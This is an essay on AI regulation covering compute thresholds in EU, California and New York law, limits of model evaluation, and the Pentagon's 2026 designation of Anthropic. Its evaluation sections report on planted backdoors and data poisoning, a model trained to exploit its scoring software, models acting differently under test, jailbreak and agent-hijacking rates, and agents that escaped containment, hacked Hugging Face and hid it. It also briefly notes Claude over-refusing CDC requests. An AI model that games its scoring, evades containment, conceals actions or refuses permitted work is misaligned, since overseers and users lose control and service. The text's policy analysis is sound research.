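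A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This might work for Mistral Large, a French model from February 2024. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just over the threshold, and its developer could easily show that newer models are far more capable.

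The Commission can also designate a model below the line, according to its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). For models that power agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. V3 could come under the Act's stricter duties this way, but only if the Commission investigated it and built a case. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the line will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has few staff and they can use the line to decide which models to examine.

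The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if its own training used more than a third of the original's computation. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well above this threshold, since Cursor's training used about three times as much computation as the Kimi base.

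A company that doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model can use a substitute figure. If the original poses systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost exactly what DeepSeek used to train V3. Very few companies that adapt a model to read tax forms will use anywhere near that much.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

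Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report on it when releasing it. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

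Under California's law, unlike the EU's, a developer cannot escape the threshold by showing that its model is harmless. Officials also cannot add a dangerous model that used less computation. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only lawmakers can adopt them.

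New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law. They also gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

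The original New York bill covered models that exceeded both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. The amendments removed the cost test and the distillation provision, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Illinois has adopted the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

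The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers of models above it to notify the government and share their safety test results. No model on the market had reached it at the time. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

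Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024. They relied on scaling laws, the observed relationships between the amount of computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they malfunction.

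Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so a developer plans it carefully and knows approximately how much compute it will use before it starts. The developer can then protect the model from theft during training, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late for that. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer also can't easily use less compute without making a worse model, at least while its methods stay the same.

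Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $7 million, and for one of 10<sup>26</sup> about $70 million. These figures cover only the final run, not staff or failed experiments. A university department that trains a small model to read medieval handwriting will be so far below the threshold that it won't need to count its operations.

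Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because it predicts risk only through three imperfect links. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better text prediction tends to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier. If each link were a correlation of 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.5. The link between capability and risk is particularly loose because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well people can defend themselves.

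They therefore treat compute only as a first filter, much as the EU uses a threshold of at least 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks. They would use other rules for harms that have little to do with a model's size, such as unfair hiring decisions or copyright infringement.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker opposed compute thresholds the same year. In passages quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thresholds written into law "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler replied that some of these concerns were relevant, but that Hooker had misrepresented existing laws and paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. Both sides agreed that compute is a poor measure of danger, but disagreed about whether it is good enough for choosing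 which models to examine and how long it would remain so.

### What has changed since 2024

Hooker's warning about speed has held up better than Heim and Koessler's prediction that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Four months after they published, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. The 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, which Heim co-wrote, reports that the link between capabilities and pre-training, the large first stage of training, has weakened. Erben and colleagues add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

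DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with far less computation. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training computation of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, its estimate was 4.6 times the true figure, so V2 performed like a model trained with far more computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that this will become common, because each further increase in computation brings a smaller improvement and models trained with less computation can catch up. This prediction comes from a mathematical model, and the paper warns that new training methods could change it.

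In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later training, such as reinforcement learning, usually added around 1% to the computation, and developers repeated it so often that re-counting would have been a burden. Under that rule, an official would have ignored about three-quarters of the computation used to train Composer 2. The 2025 study recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing a model's parameters. California's law already counts reinforcement learning.

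Even a full count may understate what the extra training achieves. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A fivefold gain would make V3 perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by training V3 further after pre-training.

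**Computation at the time of use.** Every existing threshold law counts the computation used to train a model, and none counts the computation used to run it, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A model uses about a hundred times as much computation when it writes 50,000 tokens of working before it answers as when it writes 500, and it may solve much harder problems, but its training total stays the same. The training total also stays the same when someone runs a thousand copies of an agent together.

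This matters less for the very largest developers, because they usually build reasoning models on top of large ones. Epoch AI thinks o1 and its successor o3 probably exceed the EU's threshold, though it can't estimate their exact compute totals, and that the smaller o3-mini probably falls below it. Yet o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, so the threshold probably separates two models with similar abilities in those fields.

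**Training on a larger model's outputs.** Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on all of it. Generating the text takes the two operations per parameter per token described earlier, or about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training the small model adds about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The EU's Act says that the cumulative total should include computation for generating training text, but the small model still ends up at less than a tenth of the threshold. The total excludes the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train the larger model. A small model rarely learns everything the larger model can do, but it may learn the capabilities that worry regulators. New York's original clause on distilled models would have addressed this gap.

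Compute still has some use. Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 also shows that performance and compute were closely related among ordinary language models, although Epoch doesn't trust the method for reasoning models. An error of that size matters little when a regulator wants to separate a model of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP from Grok 3, which used about 4,600 times as much, but it matters a great deal for a model at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The thresholds still seem good at identifying the largest developers' leading models, but poor at finding the efficient models that follow a few months later.

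### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22. Some of its estimates show how loosely the legal categories fit:

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> (from the formula) | No | No |
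| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | Yes | Probably |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

Forecasters expect the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to grow quickly. Epoch AI's median projection in 2025 was about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2030 is from 61, if investment stalls, to 528, if AI becomes very profitable and many companies build large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>. Its authors think their central estimates are probably too low because their database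 leaves out many models.

These forecasts count a model once even if its developer releases several versions. Epoch AI, for example, treats V3 and R1 as one model. A law that treated each version separately would cover many more models.

As computation gets cheaper, thresholds that once covered only the richest laboratories could also soon cover well-funded start-ups. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026.

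#### Raising or lowering the line

Regulators who want to update a compute threshold must first decide what it is for. If they want to examine the most advanced models, they should raise it as training runs grow. They should lower it as developers learn to train models with less computation if the aim is to examine every model that has a particular dangerous capability.

A compute threshold can track the largest training runs or a fixed level of ability, and these aims soon require very different thresholds. The compute used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Suppose this continues and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would rise to 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it tracked the largest runs, or fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> if it tracked a fixed ability. The lower threshold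 would cover hundreds of models, most of them probably harmless.

Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would keep the number of models manageable, but a model doesn't become safe because better ones appear. If a model can help a novice break into a power company's network in 2026, it can probably still do so in 2029, even if it ranks two-hundredth by then. The power company may have improved its defences in the meantime, but a regulator couldn't learn that from a ranking of models.

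In the EU, much of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). An October paper, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), still gives the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup>.

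Raising the threshold would release Mistral Large and other ageing models from the presumption, but the Commission would still have to use its power to designate to bring in efficient models like V3.

### Covering developers instead of models

Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal that the law should cover large developers, whatever models they make. A regulator would have to watch a dozen companies instead of potentially hundreds of models, and most of those companies would stay on the list from year to year.

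Such a law would also avoid several of the problems with counting operations. If OpenAI trained a small model on a large one's outputs, the regulator could examine the small model because the law would cover the company. Nobody would have to decide whether the computation for generating text counts towards the total, or whether a model with new reinforcement learning is a new model. The regulator could also look at how the company uses models internally before releasing them.

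California and New York already apply a weaker version, since their heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is an odd measure of a company's ability to build dangerous AI. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would avoid the heavier duties, however large its models. The Saudi oil company Aramco has trained a model of about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it trained one above 10<sup>26</sup>, it would count as a large developer because of its oil sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using annual spending on AI research instead, which would handle both cases better.

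Spending is harder to check than computation in some ways. Accountants can disagree about whether a chip that serves customers by day and trains models at night is a research expense. A regulator can demand the accounts of a company in California, but it may not be able to get them from one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for anyone to calculate its training computation, but no one can work out the company's annual spending from the price of one training run.

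A threshold set in dollars also corresponds to more computation as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, New York's original $100 million test would have exempted models below about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If prices kept falling at the rate they cite, the exemption would reach about 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2026. This helps lawmakers who want to track the most expensive models, because the compute cutoff rises without an amendment.

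The main weakness of a spending test is that it would miss a small company that releases a dangerous model. Such a company might adapt a powerful open-weight model, or find a cheaper training method that the large laboratories missed. By the time it grew enough to be covered, anyone could have downloaded its model. If *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* is right that cheap models will catch up, lawmakers will face this problem whether they measure a developer's spending or a model's training compute. Another possible test is the number of users, which the Commission's research centre has published a method for measuring in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. This test would suit harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as biased answers, but it wouldn't help with biological weapons, because a single user could make one.

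### Listing dangerous capabilities

Lawmakers could avoid proxies altogether by naming the capabilities they fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each already have a safety policy that requires stronger protections once a model reaches certain capabilities. California's law builds on these policies by requiring large developers to publish a plan that explains how they set such thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. The state uses computation and revenue to determine which companies must do this, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

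Maldonado wants CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models for the US government, to write a common definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most advanced models with a general measure that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers. Either approach could identify V3 as a capable model despite its modest training compute.

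A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, but it can measure a capability only after training has produced it. A company might therefore discover that a model needs strong security when the model is already on a poorly protected server. Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler prefer to use computation first, then measure capabilities to decide which protections a model needs.

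The timing problem is much worse when reaching the capability is itself illegal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines the forbidden systems as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also ban other dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

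The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. That criticism looks right for the definition based on human performance. Few people could match DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the mathematics and science questions in CAISI's tests, and it can also write software and translate. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how many fields count as a broad range. If the standard is an average adult, V4 Pro would probably be illegal, even though it was behind the best American models overall.

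Defenders of the bill could reply that drafters can fix this, for example by requiring a system to outperform leading experts in nearly every field. A narrower definition would spare more existing models, but it would also let developers get closer to the systems the sponsors want to prevent. The part about disempowering humanity wouldn't cover ordinary office tools, but it would be very hard to test. Evaluators can check whether a model writes a convincing plan, but they can't safely test whether the plan would work.

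The ability to subvert a shutdown command is easier to observe. Testers can tell a model to stop in a sealed environment and see whether it does. This test would also look for behavior close to a recent failure. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. A compute threshold could have prompted a regulator to examine the model behind those agents, but the model's training compute would have been the same if none of them had escaped.

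## Can individual models be assessed accurately, quickly and fairly?

A compute threshold can select which models to examine, but evaluators still have to examine them. Doing so requires tests that measure the right things, enough staff to finish before the next model comes out, and a procedure that lets the developer answer the findings. In 2026 the US government twice restricted Anthropic's models, and both times the company objected that officials had skipped much of that procedure.

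### What a test before deployment can establish

Evaluators usually begin by deciding what would make a model unacceptable, such as an ability to help a novice break into a power company's network. They give the model tasks that require that ability, then try to get past its safeguards (red-teaming). A buyer can also test the model on samples of its own work and have staff check the answers.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a procedure the Pentagon already had for assessing each new Claude model. Before anyone uses a new model in operations, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic answers the Pentagon's feedback but neither runs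 nor supervises the tests.

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one success is enough. It can't prove the opposite, since another evaluator might succeed with a better prompt or more time. For ordinary mistakes, though, evaluators can put a limit on what they have missed. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly

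3 / *n*.

If a tax office tests a model on 300 letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. An office that handles 200,000 letters a year could still get almost 2,000 of them badly wrong, so it might want a larger test. This estimate also assumes that the test letters resemble the ones that will arrive later. A sample from March would be a poor guide to the model's performance on letters written after a change in the tax law.

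### Why evaluators disagree

Chance alone produces some disagreement between evaluators. If a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of task, and two evaluators each give it 50 such tasks, the two scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time.

The testing set-up can matter much more. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one developed with British colleagues succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate across a set of tasks from 57% to 80%. An official who saw only the 11% figure might have approved an agent that a determined attacker could easily hijack.

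The amount of computation that evaluators allow also changes the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated cyberattacks and reported in March 2026 that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Epoch AI found that the software connecting a model to its tools also affects scores, changing GPT-5's results on one programming benchmark by up to 11% and those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A supplier using excellent tools and a government laboratory using basic ones can therefore honestly report quite different abilities for the same model.

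Evaluators who stop early may also miss weaknesses. In December 2025 AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts looked for a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biological requests. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. An evaluator who stopped after an hour would have passed the newer model. AISI had found such jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule that rejected any model with a known jailbreak would have rejected all of them, including the newer model with its much better safeguards.

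Testing can still be useful despite these results, but a score should come with a description of the tools, time and number of attempts behind it. A buyer should also compare models under the same conditions, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and its American competitors.

### Behaviour that somebody planted

Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to rule out than ordinary mistakes. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote flawed code when the prompt gave a particular year. The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests cannot rule out such behaviour, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that evaluators are unlikely to try. Even a clean result on 300,000 prompts may mean only that none of them contained the trigger.

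Planting a simple behaviour in a model may not take much effort. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had learned from far more text. Gibberish is easy to plant and fairly harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model sabotage code for certain users only.

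Evaluators are more likely to find problems if they can see more of the model. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not. An agency that rents a hosted chatbot has the same limited access as the fourth team.

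Models may also behave differently when tested. A good result is therefore better evidence of a model's competence than of its trustworthiness, so an office that handles sensitive files should still limit what the model can access.

### More models than evaluators

Developers release models faster than most governments can make decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and February 2026. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate its models, compared with months for GPT-4.

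The three main government evaluators have very different resources and powers:

- AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models in just over two years. It relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.
- CAISI has been much poorer. Congress set aside $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, about a ninth of AISI's later budget. It also depends on voluntary access, which lasts at most 30 days under the executive order of June 2026.
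- The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them did other work, such as promoting European AI research. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model through its programming interface or source code, and to appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The AI Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

These resources could be enough to assess the most advanced models. The models that Epoch AI lists as above the EU's compute threshold came from 12 developers. If each developer releases four models a year and a team needs three weeks to test one, the work takes 144 weeks, or about three teams working all year. If every model also has two important updates that take a week each to test, the total rises to 240 weeks, or about five teams. AISI's record of roughly 15 models a year suggests that real evaluations take more effort than this, but a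 well-funded institute could plausibly assess them all.

No institute could assess every model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than two million, most of them small or derived from other models. Governments need some category to decide which models to assess, even if they want to judge each of those individually.

Agencies face a different shortage, because they have to assess particular uses as well as models. The 445 high-impact uses that Brookings counted would take 890 weeks of work if each took two weeks. That is about 19 people working full-time for a year across 41 agencies, which the US government could easily afford. Staffing is still difficult because each agency needs only part of several specialists' time, and the work continues after an assessor signs the form.

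*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports what officials said about staffing at a conference that October. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources or contract support to keep a person checking AI's work. Rojas would let agents run unsupervised only with minimal permissions, on well-defended networks that the department monitors continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted people to stay involved. At the Library of Congress, staff often submit more AI experiments than the library can support.

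Rojas's approach is partly sensible, since permissions can protect files without anyone watching every action. But permissions don't show whether an agent has wrongly rejected a farmer's loan application. Someone has to check a sample of its decisions against the files, and a department that cannot spare a person to supervise the agent may not be able to spare one for that.

The National Nuclear Security Administration has reduced the problem by using only specific models, which it monitors continuously. Its IT director called this choice "purposeful", according to Will. An agency that allows three models can know each of them well. It will probably miss a few good ones, but a short list protects it better than approvals that nobody has time to check.

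### When the model changes

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how much a model can change without a new name. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's automated tests and trials with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

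Reassessment is simpler when the supplier cannot change the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon therefore knows when to retest. With an ordinary hosted chatbot, the Pentagon relies on the supplier to report changes.

An agency can keep a fixed set of its own cases and run them again after every update. Detecting small changes requires a large set. If an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, the agency needs to check roughly 1,100 letters with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. At three minutes a letter, checking one version takes 55 hours. Software can do a first check and pass doubtful answers to staff, which makes the work manageable, but the agency then has to check the software too.

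Repeating the whole assessment after every minor interface change would be wasteful. A system with new permissions or a new underlying model should get a full test, while a change to the filters might need only the fixed set. The agency has to know about either kind of change, so requiring suppliers to report updates, as GSA's clause does, may improve accuracy more than another week of testing before the purchase.

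### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's decision about Anthropic named an individual company, but it was not based on a test of the company's models.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security. The contract terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software and could see little of what the Pentagon did with the models.

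In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said the Pentagon would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

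Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began to comply at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The Pentagon's components then had 180 days to remove the company's products.

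#### The grounds

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. He also objected to Anthropic's conduct. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, questioned the use of Claude in an active operation and, in his view, become increasingly hostile in the press.

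Testing could have addressed several of these worries. The Pentagon could look for bias by giving Claude and its competitors the same prompts, and it already evaluated every new version before use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the government's record contains no discussion of those evaluations and no explanation of why they would miss hidden biases or degradation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no means of reaching a model on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and the record contains no technical account of how Anthropic could do so.

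One incident somewhat supported the worry about reliability. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency was dissatisfied. An army medical unit could reasonably want to know whether a model would refuse questions about anthrax, and it could find out by asking the model such questions.

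#### The California ruling

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The first, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The company also didn't meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The law requires the Pentagon to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this in his letter, but the record showed no sign that anyone had considered such measures. The law also didn't allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

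By then the government had retreated from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted this. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later the government discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

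The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's position, says this still undervalues what the military must be able to demand, because a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's contract terms, but a weaker one for calling the company a threat, since the Pentagon could read the restrictions in the contract.

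#### The appeals court's decision

The second law was the supply-chain act of 2018. The Pentagon used a procedure under it that, unlike the one behind the DeepSeek order, did not include an investigation by the council. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

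The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority reasoned that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims, although Lin had ruled the other way on them.

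The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The act covers sabotage, malicious functions and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as arranging, operating or controlling something with skill. On that reading, Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

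The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. Suppose a company licenses mapping software for training exercises only and says openly that it will enforce the licence. If the Pentagon found that limit unreasonable, it could apparently treat the company as a supply-chain risk, however well the software worked.

The majority also gave weight to unpredictability, a property of every language model. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon would have to exclude Claude's competitors too. Only the restrictions and the dispute distinguished Anthropic from its competitors, and neither required a finding about how Claude performed.

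Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The company says in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

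In the meantime the designation under the 2018 act stands and Lin's ruling against the other designation remains in effect, so contractors have to work out what they can do. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor could therefore drop Claude even from work unrelated to the military, although Lin ruled that the Pentagon could not demand this.

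In January Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use". The Pentagon could more easily have avoided terms it disliked by applying that category rule to Anthropic and ending the contract when the company refused. Any supplier with similar restrictions would have received the same treatment, and officials would not have needed to show that Claude was dangerous.

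### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second decision concerned two specific models and did involve a test of sorts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government used its export control powers to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026.

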